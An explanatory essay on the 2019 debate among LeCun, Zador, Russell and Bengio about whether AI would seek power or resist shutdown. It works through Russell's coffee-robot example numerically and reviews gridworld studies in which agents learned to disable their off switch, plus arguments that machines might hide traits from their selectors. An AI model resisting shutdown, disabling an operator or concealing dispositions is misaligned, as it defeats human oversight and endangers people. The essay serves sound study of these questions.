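# The 2019 debate between LeCun, Zador, Russell and Bengio on whether AI would seek power

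## The op-ed, the Facebook thread and the ideas behind them

On 26 September 2019 Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun. They argued that intelligent machines would have no drive to dominate people, because machines never went through the evolution that gave primates such a drive. LeCun posted the piece on Facebook. In the comments, several prominent AI researchers, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, discussed whether a machine with no urge to survive or rule might still resist shutdown or gather power because that would help it finish the job people gave it. Zador and LeCun had not addressed this question in the piece.

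The debate was about *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AI would seek power because agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. By 2019 the claim was more than a decade old, and LeCun and Russell had already argued about it in interviews and magazine articles. On Facebook they answered each other directly. Ben Pace copied the comments that year to LessWrong, a discussion site he helps to run, under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

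### The participants

LeCun and Bengio were old allies who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton. They won it for their work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. According to TNW (2020), LeCun was among those who kept faith in such networks through an "AI winter", when money and interest were scarce. When the op-ed appeared, he was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Facebook, according to his Scientific American author page. The argument thus took place on his employer's platform, which soon also provided one of the main examples.

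Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995 (Carnegie Council, 2020). He also wrote a book on the question in dispute, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which came out on 8 October 2019, twelve days after the op-ed.

Zador studies brains rather than building AI systems, and much of the op-ed's evidence comes from animal behaviour. Francesca Rossi worked at IBM and was general chair of the 2020 conference of the AAAI, one of the main scientific societies for AI. Richard Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Elliot Olds asked the question that started the debate, and Yuri Barzov added two short comments near the end.

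### Objectives, instrumental goals and MDPs

The participants used a handful of technical terms without stopping to explain them.

An *objective function* is the quantity that designers build or train a machine to maximize or minimize. In the thread, Russell gave the examples of a program that labels photographs, which might minimize its total number of errors, and a social media feed, which might maximize clicks. LeCun also applied the phrase to people and institutions. In his usage, evolution hardwired some parts of the human objective function, and education and laws supply others.

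An *instrumental goal* is one that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. LeCun's example was "don't steal", a rule that people adopt to avoid punishment. A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a mathematical model of choice. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and the agent picks an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent collects a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), which may be zero. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected total reward. Only reward counts in the model, so harm to a bystander doesn't lower the agent's total unless the designer includes a penalty for it. An action that earns no reward itself still belongs to the optimal policy if it makes enough later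 reward more likely. Taking such an action is how an agent pursues an instrumental goal in an MDP, which is why Russell could describe his point in the thread as simple mathematics. A "toy" MDP is a tiny one made up to isolate a single effect, and how far its results apply to real machines is a separate question.

*Value alignment* means making a machine's objectives match what people want. In an essay for Edge, a website of short pieces by scientists, Russell distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips might invent astonishing technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Its decisions would still be "just plain dumb" because its goal would be wrong, and more intelligence would not fix that.

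Before the thread began, LeCun had already publicly accepted that a badly specified goal could make a powerful machine dangerous without any malice. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released on 31 August 2019, he discussed HAL, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said there was nothing evil about HAL and called it a case of value misalignment. If a powerful machine is given an objective without constraints such as not killing people, he said, it will do damage in pursuing that objective. He compared the missing constraints to the laws that societies use to stop people from doing bad things, and that comparison became central to his side of the argument. Less than four weeks later, HAL appeared again in the op-ed, as an example of the science-fiction idea that a clever computer will do anything to survive.

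### From Omohundro to Bostrom

People have thought about switching off disobedient machines since the first years of computing. In a 1951 radio lecture quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine's operation, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. The 2003 edition of Russell's textbook, written with Peter Norvig, repeats a suggestion by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might take over all of Earth's resources to build bigger computers. These were separate warnings, and the general claim that many goals lead to the same few sub-goals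 took shape a little later.

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a goal and the ability to reason about how best to reach it will do better by that goal if it continues to exist, has more resources and improves its own workings. It will also do better if nobody alters the goal, since a later version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. The system could protect itself in ways no animal can, such as by placing copies of itself in distant locations. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something specifically counteracts them, not that the system has urges or feelings. LeCun's main reply to Russell would be that designers would of course build in something to counteract them.

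The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished it from his *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list of these goals resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The thesis is about what is likely across many agents and doesn't predict the final goals of any particular machine.

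Zador and LeCun in effect accepted the first of these theses. "Intelligence does not provide the goal itself, merely the means to achieve it," they wrote in the op-ed. They found this reassuring because people would then choose the goals. Bostrom started from the same premise but thought it left open what means an AI would use to reach its goals.

In his Edge essay, Russell credits Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining why misaligned values become dangerous as machines get better at making decisions. His slides for the talk *AI: The Story So Far* give the whole argument in two lines: whatever its primary goal, a machine is more likely to succeed if it maintains its own existence and acquires more resources.

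### The quarrel before the thread

LeCun had made a shorter version of the op-ed's argument four years earlier, in an interview with the BBC technology reporter Jane Wakefield published on 15 September 2015 as *Intelligent Machines: What does Facebook want with AI?* Asked about killer robots, he said that takeovers like those in *The Terminator* or *Ex Machina* were entertaining but "not realistic at all". He said people find it hard to imagine an intelligent being without human drives because humans are the only example they know. Humans do bad things to one another, he argued, because of drives programmed into their brains: self-preservation, the desire to reproduce, and a need for food that leads to a need for power. He saw "absolutely no reason" to build robots with such drives.

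Eight days later, Tech Insider published an interview with him by the reporter Guia Marie Del Prado. Business Insider also carried it, as *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues cite the interview for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. They contrast that view with Omohundro's paper and a line they credit to Russell: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

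Russell had used the coffee robot example by June 2016, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, an article for Scientific American, which later ran the op-ed. In more formal wording than the famous version, he wrote that a machine "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead", and that a robot whose sole directive was to fetch coffee would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He argued that the wish to stay in existence follows from having any purpose at all, and is neither innate to the machine nor put there by its makers. In the same article he dismissed as "just silly" Hollywood's notion of a machine consciousness that spontaneously turns evil, so he had agreed with Zador and LeCun about the Terminator scenario itself three years before they wrote the op-ed.

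Russell's slides have a snappier version of the line about coffee. They list bad reasons for ignoring the problem, including the advice not to put in "human" goals like self-preservation, which is very close to what LeCun told the BBC. Beneath it, Russell answers that death isn't bad in itself, but that it is hard to fetch the coffee afterwards.

The disagreement became personal in March 2017, when Maureen Dowd wrote a long article for Vanity Fair about Elon Musk and his fears of AI. LeCun later pasted the relevant passage into the Facebook thread. In it, Dowd reports LeCun's remark to the BBC and Russell's response that the idea that machines would have no self-preservation instinct was "simply and mathematically false". Russell told her that a machine with any goal has a reason to stay in existence, and that a machine sent to fetch coffee would kill a person who threatened it on the way.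 He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms".

LeCun had told the BBC that there was no reason to *build* such drives into robots, whereas Russell was rebutting the claim that robots would not *have* them. One can agree with LeCun that nobody needs to install a survival instinct and still agree with Russell that similar behaviour could arise without one.

LeCun still remembered the insult in 2019, and complained in the thread that Russell "has called me stupid". The passage he pasted does not contain that word, and he was presumably thinking of the remark about simple terms. He insisted that he understood instrumental convergence perfectly well, but thought it was relevant only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them idiotic objectives with no safeguards.

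### The course of the discussion

Pace's copy runs to 33 comments by eight people. LeCun wrote nine of them, Bengio eight and Russell seven; Zador wrote three.

Olds began by telling LeCun that smart people who worry about AI seeking power do so because power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal. He gave the example of a machine meant to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist shutdown because that would interfere with its goal. Olds said LeCun had often written that such fears were overblown but that he had never seen LeCun address this point directly. Russell followed with his toy example, in which an agent rewarded only for fetching coffee does best by disabling a human who might switch it off. He concluded that the point "cannot be addressed" because it was a mathematical observation.

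Bengio opened a second comment thread by saying that he would be curious about LeCun's response to Russell's point, and nearly all the rest of the debate followed from that comment. LeCun gave five numbered reasons to think the danger avoidable, the first being that a robot has no more use for self-preservation once it has delivered the coffee. Zador supported him and asked who had decided that disabling the human was optimal. Russell replied that Zador had changed the problem. LeCun compared a machine without safeguards to a car without brakes, which he said nobody would be stupid enough to build. Rossi asked why anyone would make machines that did not share human values, and Russell answered that people were doing it "all the time".

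Bengio said the debate was becoming a healthy one. He summarised it over three consecutive comments and added his own worry that a careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system, regardless of what experts knew how to do. Zador agreed with much of the summary. The discussion then moved from robots and coffee to corporations, laws and Facebook itself. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before, and gave this as an example of people correcting an objective. Russell cited the same change as proof that people install bad objectives.

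LeCun also questioned whether there was anything to discuss yet. Until somebody had the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Near the end he listed points on which he thought he and Russell might agree, and one on which they perhaps did not: the risk of inadvertently building a system with enough power to threaten humanity and a bad objective that nobody could modify. In the copy of the thread, Russell does not reply to the list. In the last comment, Bengio writes that as agents grow more powerful, their mistakes do more damage and leave less time for correction.

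### How the text survives

Pace posted the conversation on LessWrong and on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers, saying he was reproducing it "for posterity". He improved the formatting, fixed some typos, and offered to make changes if anyone he quoted asked. He seems to have edited lightly, since small errors remain, including a misspelling of Zador's name in one of Bengio's comments.

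The copy has no time stamps, so it does not show how long the debate lasted. The order of the comments is also not a reliable guide to who was answering whom. For example, Russell's last four comments appear together but respond to remarks LeCun made at several points further up. The versions in circulation also differ slightly. A stored copy of the LessWrong page lacks two of LeCun's points that appear in the copy on GreaterWrong, an alternative way of reading the same site.

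## LeCun and Zador's case that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Why would an AI, even a sentient one, want to take over the world? "It wouldn't," Zador and LeCun answered in Scientific American. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goals. It favoured whatever improved survival and reproduction, and it built these aims into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms as instincts.
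3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never needed to evolve a survival instinct.
4. An AI's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and it will have a drive to survive or dominate only if people put one in.

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on the unstated assumption that only evolution or deliberate design could make a machine cling to power. If something else could, the fact that machines never evolved would be little comfort.

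LeCun and Zador also explained why so many people believe that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Humans descend from primates, often violent ones, among whom intelligence was key to social dominance and so to having offspring. People therefore tend to confuse being clever with wanting to be in charge. They compared intelligence to other useful adaptations, such as horns, sharp claws and flight, and argued that it does not create a drive to dominate, just as horns help an animal win a fight without making it want to fight.

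LeCun and Zador also thought that worrying about the Terminator distracted people from much more likely dangers. They thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, which might lead to new kinds of warfare. They cited a prediction that AI might eventually displace 47 percent of American jobs, and warned that inequality could grow unless governments changed their fiscal policies. They also mentioned failures in systems that lives depend on, and "unknown unknowns". All of these worried them more than an accidental takeover. In the worst case they could imagine, armies of superintelligent robots would fight a third world war, still under human command. The evolutionary argument supports that last claim only if a machine with no urge to rule would also have no other reason to stop obeying.

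### Elephants, orangutans and chess programs

The op-ed's evidence came mostly from animals. Zador and LeCun suggested that if humans had evolved from elephants or orangutans, they might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of dominance. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy and no matriarch in charge. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. They added that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

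The elephants are the strongest part of this evidence. Males and females of the same species presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so intelligence alone cannot explain why the males fight for rank and the females do not. The claim about testosterone is weaker, because Zador and LeCun gave no measurements to support it and two species are a small sample.

Zador returned to this theme in the comments that Pace preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He thought people were blinded by their own warped perspective. They focus on scenarios in which a robot kills, he wrote, because killing is one of the main solutions humans fall back on, although it is not a particularly common one in nature.

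These examples show that an intelligent creature can lack an urge to dominate. They are weaker evidence about what such a creature would do if controlling others helped it get something else. Zador and LeCun say that male elephants fight because winning leads to mating. Evolution gave them the urge because dominance helped them reproduce. A machine that could plan ahead might see that dominance would help it reach a goal, and seek dominance without having the urge.

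In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry observed that people have been selecting chess programs for greater ability for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He concluded that greater ability does not automatically bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance. This is a good reply to the claim that skill by itself breeds ambition, but a chess program has no opportunity to be ambitious. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich had written in an earlier paper, *The Selfish Machine?*, that such a program has a narrow, short-sighted goal and no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world. It could hardly protect its off switch, because it has no way of representing one.

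### Is evolution the only source of such drives?

When the debate took place, Alex Turner was trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists. He later criticised the debate on his website, turntrout. Among other things, he disputed the claim beneath the op-ed's headline that AI never had to evolve, so it has no survival instinct and therefore no urge to dominate. Turner pointed out that this does not follow, because even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that did not evolve might have one for another reason. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer, but some people who have never smoked get it too.

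Zador and LeCun were a little more careful in the main text of the op-ed, where they wrote that AI systems "did not need to" evolve a survival instinct. That wording is compatible with AI systems acquiring one by another route. A fair reading is that their argument was about evidence. Natural selection is known to produce these drives and AI has not been through it, so anyone who expects the drives in AI ought to name another cause. Read that way, the argument is not a fallacy, but its strength depends on the reasons for ruling out other causes. Critics have proposed several such causes: a machine might protect itself as a means to its goal, competition between AI systems might act as a form of selection, or a machine might learn the drive from people.

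The op-ed's definition of intelligence makes it particularly vulnerable to the first of these proposals. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. This is enough for Russell's argument, because a system that knows a shutdown would keep it from its goal can apply that knowledge by preventing the shutdown.

Turner did think they had raised at least one good point in asking why people, who choose an AI's objective, must choose one that rewards seeking power. This point and the animal evidence together form the op-ed's strongest argument. Some intelligent animals don't try to control everything around them, so intelligence evidently can exist without that drive, and designers have good reason to aim for AI that lacks it. Russell's claim that almost any goal gives a machine some reason to stay switched on doesn't fully answer this argument,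 because designers can also choose how a machine should pursue its goal.

It is also unclear how directly people choose a machine's goal. Turner has since added a warning to his article that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, which he now considers a serious misconception. He sees the rewards given during training more as a tool that gradually shapes the machine's inner workings than as a statement of its goal. This makes Russell's picture of an agent maximising its reward less realistic. It is also a problem for LeCun and Zador's case, because developers who write down a harmless objective cannot assume that the trained system will adopt it.

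### LeCun's claim that instrumental goals are weak

On Facebook, LeCun replied directly to Russell's kind of argument with a point that had not appeared in the op-ed. "Instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives," he wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He asked how else one could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans do not show domination behaviour. His reasoning seems to be that an orangutan is clever enough to benefit from bullying its neighbours and has goals, such as getting food, that bullying would serve. Orangutans would therefore dominate one another if usefulness were enough to produce domination. Because they don't, LeCun inferred that a drive has to be built in before it strongly affects behaviour.

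Turner singled out this passage as an example of the debate's poor reasoning. When another reader asked what was wrong with it, he replied that LeCun was claiming too much. He accepted that orangutans are some evidence that minds of a relevant kind need not prioritise power, but he could think of other explanations for their behaviour. Orangutans might act differently if they were much more capable, or they might have a kind of mind that engineers would find hard to reproduce or be unlikely to build. He also noted that on one reading the claim is true by definition, since an instrumental goal always serves some other objective and so cannot compete with it.

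He then restated the point in a form he thought much better. Some animals, such as humans, seem to have power-seeking drives, and others, such as orangutans, do not. It must therefore be possible to design agents of at least some intelligence that do not seek power, and designers will be trying to do so. Why expect the results to resemble humans more than orangutans? Turner still had a reservation about this version, because it assumes that minds can be placed on a single scale between the two species, and it is not obvious where a personal computer would go on that scale. But he said that on reflection he would not have singled out LeCun's remark for such strong ridicule.

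Another commenter used the same example to argue the opposite. Even among orangutans, which seem unusually docile for primates, competition between males can become violent and occasionally ends in death, so the tendency to seek power might be hard to weed out. This was awkward for LeCun because he and Zador had mentioned the fights between males themselves. His later phrase about a "lack of domination behavior" fits female orangutans much better than males.

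A largely solitary ape may also have little to gain from ruling others. Instrumental reasoning favours seeking power only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so the fact that orangutans do not seek to dominate others does not show that instrumental goals motivate animals weakly. LeCun's own example of an instrumental goal was avoiding theft for fear of punishment. He considered laws a clumsier way to shape behaviour than changing a machine's built-in objective directly, but if fear of punishment can keep much of a population from stealing, instrumental goals are strong enough to matter.

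### Could competition between AI systems act as natural selection?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety rejected the premise that AI escapes evolution. He relied on the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires DNA, and Hendrycks argued that AI meets all three. Developers produce many different systems, they base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds. Even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.

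In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second instruction leaves an agent with more options, and though it may rarely use them, it will do better than its law-abiding rivals when breaking the law is profitable and safe. Other companies will then adopt similar agents. Ruthless behaviour could spread this way without anybody trying to design a ruthless machine. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", but he means only that their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whatever they intend. Lions that kill other males' cubs are selfish in this sense. He expected the process to run much faster than in animals because AI generations can be very short.

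Part of Hendrycks's argument does not depend on selection. Like Russell, he expected many agents to protect themselves because they cannot achieve their goals unless they keep functioning. Selection adds a reason to think that agents with such habits would become more common once they existed, even if some developers built only well-behaved ones.

Boudry and Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine?* largely in reply to Hendrycks, and they cite Zador and LeCun as examples of the optimists whose argument he challenges. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad meaning of natural selection, which includes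 breeding, to show that selection applies to AI, and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild.

Like biologists, they usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) similarly doubts Hendrycks's argument because much of what normally drives natural selection, such as large populations that reproduce and die, is scarce or missing in AI.

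This is probably the best defence of the op-ed against Hendrycks, but it changes the argument. Zador and LeCun were reassured by the absence of selection, whereas Boudry and Friederich are reassured that people do the selecting, which depends on what people select for. They say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want vicious dogs and an army might want lethal machines. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be a grave danger. They call this "going feral", the biologists' term for domesticated animals that escape human control and breed on their own. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of the biology of feral animals and plants, cautions that domestication is not always one-way, although it can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild.

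The evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels question the comparison with dogs in *Evolvable AI*. They accept much the same distinction, contrasting "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. But they think breeding itself may be riskier with AI. Farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control them, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because they are cleverer than the animals.

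Boudry replied with the example of the chess programs. He also answered the objection that nobody controls AI breeding overall, since many companies and users now copy and modify models for their own purposes. Thousands of independent breeders produced the dog breeds too, he wrote, and varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will end up with the same bad character. If some people breed AI for fraud or addiction, he argued, the harm comes from their intentions and not from blind evolution. He still finds it plausible that self-replicating AI will get loose at some point, by accident or malice, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, not a catastrophe.

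Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, identify a more basic difficulty. Breeders judge an AI system by its outward behaviour, and as systems grow more complex, such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Breeders can usually tell which dogs bite, but a machine clever enough to understand how people are selecting it could hide the trait they want to remove. Boudry and Friederich had anticipated this objection and thought it close to circular, because a machine that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it does not help much against Russell, who offers a separate explanation, instrumental convergence, of how such behaviour might begin. Boudry and Friederich explicitly left instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Boudry later dismissed it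 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) as resting on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled".

### Could AI learn human drives from human writing?

Language models did not evolve, but they learn from the writing of people who did. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, which is full of characters who fear death, want power and lie to get it. The model could pick up these patterns without anyone deciding to put them in. Zador and LeCun did not consider this possibility in their op-ed.

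Estep compares the training text to a genome. An animal's genes carry instincts shaped by selection, and human writing likewise carries human dispositions into a model, along with much that people learned during their lives. He considers this closer to Lamarckian inheritance of acquired characteristics than to Darwinian evolution. He also thinks imitation is a better explanation than a spontaneous drive for the reported cases of AI systems protecting themselves. Boudry explains apparent deception the same way. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what suits a rogue AI, he says, just as it will declare undying love in a romance.

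This explanation partly supports LeCun and Zador, because a model that is imitating a character is not seeking power as a means to its goals, and it may stop when the situation changes. Self-protective behaviour should depend heavily on how closely a situation resembles a familiar story if Estep and Boudry are right, and more on whether a shutdown would stop the model from finishing its task if Russell is right. Both explanations can hold at once, since a model might learn from people both the fear of death and the habit of planning around obstacles.

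If a model can send messages or run programs, an attempt to avoid shutdown that it copied from human text could do as much damage as a sincere one. Estep's best answer is that human writing also contains kindness, honesty and respect for rules. He cites evidence that today's models are already largely aligned with human values because they learned from human text, and suggests that the task now is to select and refine the values they take from it. He adds that these models don't have the single final goal that Omohundro and Bostrom assumed, but serve the passing goals of millions of users and contain goals "as a river contains water". Even if he is right, developers have to find and remove drives they never chose to install, whereas Zador and LeCun supposed that developers could simply leave such drives out.

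## Russell's case that a fixed objective gives a machine reason to resist shutdown

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Russell answered Zador and LeCun with a counterexample, a toy Markov decision process in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee. It also contains a "human" who has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will necessarily press this button as part of the optimal solution, even without hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

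Russell gave no numbers, but the example is simple enough to work through with made-up ones. Let the coffee be worth 1 and everything else 0, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee. The robot's expected reward is then:

- 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone
- 1 if it presses the button

If *p* is 0.01, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing is worth 1, so the robot presses. The difference is always *p*, so the robot presses whenever *p* is above zero. The calculation has no term for fear, ambition or the human's welfare.

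### What "however small" assumes

Russell could write "however small" because, in his example, pressing the button takes no time, always works, and has no side effects that might keep the robot from getting its coffee. If pressing it had any drawback, there would be some *p* so small that the robot would do better to leave the human alone.

The simplest drawback to add is that pressing the button delays the coffee by one step. In many MDPs, a reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Pressing is then worth γ, and leaving the human alone is still worth 1 − *p*, so the robot presses only if *p* is greater than 1 − γ. If *p* is again 0.01, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99. A robot with γ = 0.999 therefore presses, while one with γ = 0.98, which gives less weight to later rewards, leaves the human alone.

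The robot's impatience protects the human less when the errand is long. If the human has a 0.1 percent chance of switching the robot off at each step, the total risk over ten steps is about 1 percent, and the robot with γ = 0.98 ignores the button. Over 100 steps the risk is about 9.5 percent, and the same robot presses the button. Olds's stock-market machine has a task with no natural end, so the chance that somebody will eventually switch it off keeps growing.

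An agent can have reason to interfere with its shutdown button even if doing so only makes shutdown less likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a model of this case by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Somebody presses the button with probability *g* if the agent does nothing, and with a lower probability *f* if it interferes. For a coffee robot, interfering raises the expected reward from 1 − *g* to 1 − *f*. If interfering has no downside, even a small increase gives the robot reason to do it.

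The robot also has to know about the danger. In the comments under *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay posted on LessWrong a month after the debate, one reader defended Russell's conclusion but thought its assumptions should be explicit. The agent must be able to compute a far-sighted optimal policy, and its model of the world must include the relevant facts, because a robot can't plan around a human or a button that its model leaves out.

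### A version with a price on the button

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a similar problem as a small computer game. A robot has to cross a warehouse, moving one square at a time. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. Its path leads through a narrow corridor, where people often need to stop it from running into workers. To represent this, one square in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends, which happens after 100 steps at the latest. A button elsewhere in the warehouse disables this mechanism, but the robot has to take a longer route to reach it.

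*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the scores for the two routes. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points if nothing interrupts the robot, while the detour to the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An interrupted robot freezes, keeps losing a point per step and ends up with −100. This brings the direct route's average score down to −29, so a robot that maximises its average score will take the detour. The direct route would have the higher average only if the chance of an interruption were below about 2.8 percent.

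*Enter the Matrix* (2017) came even closer to Russell's example by including a simulated human operator, who wanders around a grid and sometimes touches a big red button. The robot then loses control of its movements and moves away from its work in a random direction. It can prevent this by going to the button and disabling it. In both games the robot disables the off switch, whereas in Russell's example it disables the person, a difference that became important when Zador objected.

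### Will a machine find the optimal policy?

Russell's claim is about the optimal policy, which a machine that learns by trial and error may never find. Leike and colleagues trained two programs, A2C and Rainbow, in the warehouse 20 times each, for a million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, even though pressing the button would have earned it a higher score.

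A2C learns from the reward it actually collects, so the episodes in which it is frozen count against the direct route. Rainbow estimates what each action would earn if it acted as well as possible afterwards. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow slightly so that, when it was frozen in the corridor, it learned from the move the interruption forced on it instead of the move it had chosen. The lost points therefore did not lower its estimate of what walking on would earn, which agreed with an earlier theoretical prediction.

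Rainbow shows that a machine can learn from reward and still be indifferent to its off switch, depending on how it learns. Russell's example leaves out how the agent learns and starts with one that already has the best policy. Rainbow is not a counterexample to Russell, because its policy was not optimal.

A machine can also leave its off switch alone because it has misunderstood the situation. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put four language models in the same warehouse without telling them the goal or the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the best possible safety score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the square and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Its score is therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave if it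 knew what the square did.

### Zador's objection that humans would retaliate

Zador doubted that killing the human was optimal. He wrote that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing humans is a considerable risk because other humans will retaliate. People might also build "protector robots" whose only purpose is to prevent other robots from killing humans. These would presumably be at least as well armed as the coffee robots, making killing even riskier.

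To add retaliation to the example, let *q* be the chance that pressing the button leads to a response that stops the robot from delivering the coffee. Pressing is then worth 1 − *q*, and the robot presses only if *q* is smaller than *p*. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.05, pressing is worth 0.95 and not pressing is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the human alone. If *q* falls to 0.001, the robot presses. If pressing also delays the coffee by one step, the robot presses only when γ(1 − *q*) is greater than 1 − *p*.

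Ordinarily the comparison favours Zador. People seldom switch off a coffee machine halfway through, and it is hard to attack somebody in an office without anyone trying to stop you. But neither number is fixed. A more capable robot would presumably be better at avoiding retaliation, which lowers *q*. And *p* would rise sharply if people noticed the robot doing something dangerous, because they would try to switch it off. If *p* were 0.95, pressing would be worthwhile even if it failed nine times out of ten. Retaliation is therefore a weaker deterrent when people most need the off switch to work.

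Retaliation also deters this robot only if it comes before the robot delivers the coffee. The robot's reward includes no penalty for what happens to it afterward, even if it is destroyed.

Russell replied sarcastically, asking whether 2 + 2 is no longer 4 because the answer would be different if one of the 2s were a 3. His claim was about the MDP "as I defined it", in which nobody retaliates. He called the proposed solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve, which suggests he meant the protector robots.

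Russell was right about the logic, since solving a different problem does not refute a claim about the original one. But Zador's question was also reasonable, because Russell had offered the example in answer to a question about real machines, and in the real world killing someone usually has consequences. Zador had also changed the scale of the example without saying so. Russell's robot switches off one human, whereas Zador wrote of destroying humanity and of a "genocide strategy", which would provoke far more resistance.

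### The forcefield and the equation

Zador also considered a robot so powerful that it need not fear retaliation. He wrote that such a robot would have infinitely many other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He thought the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal were probably close to "a set of measure 0", which means a set so small that a random choice has zero probability of landing in it.

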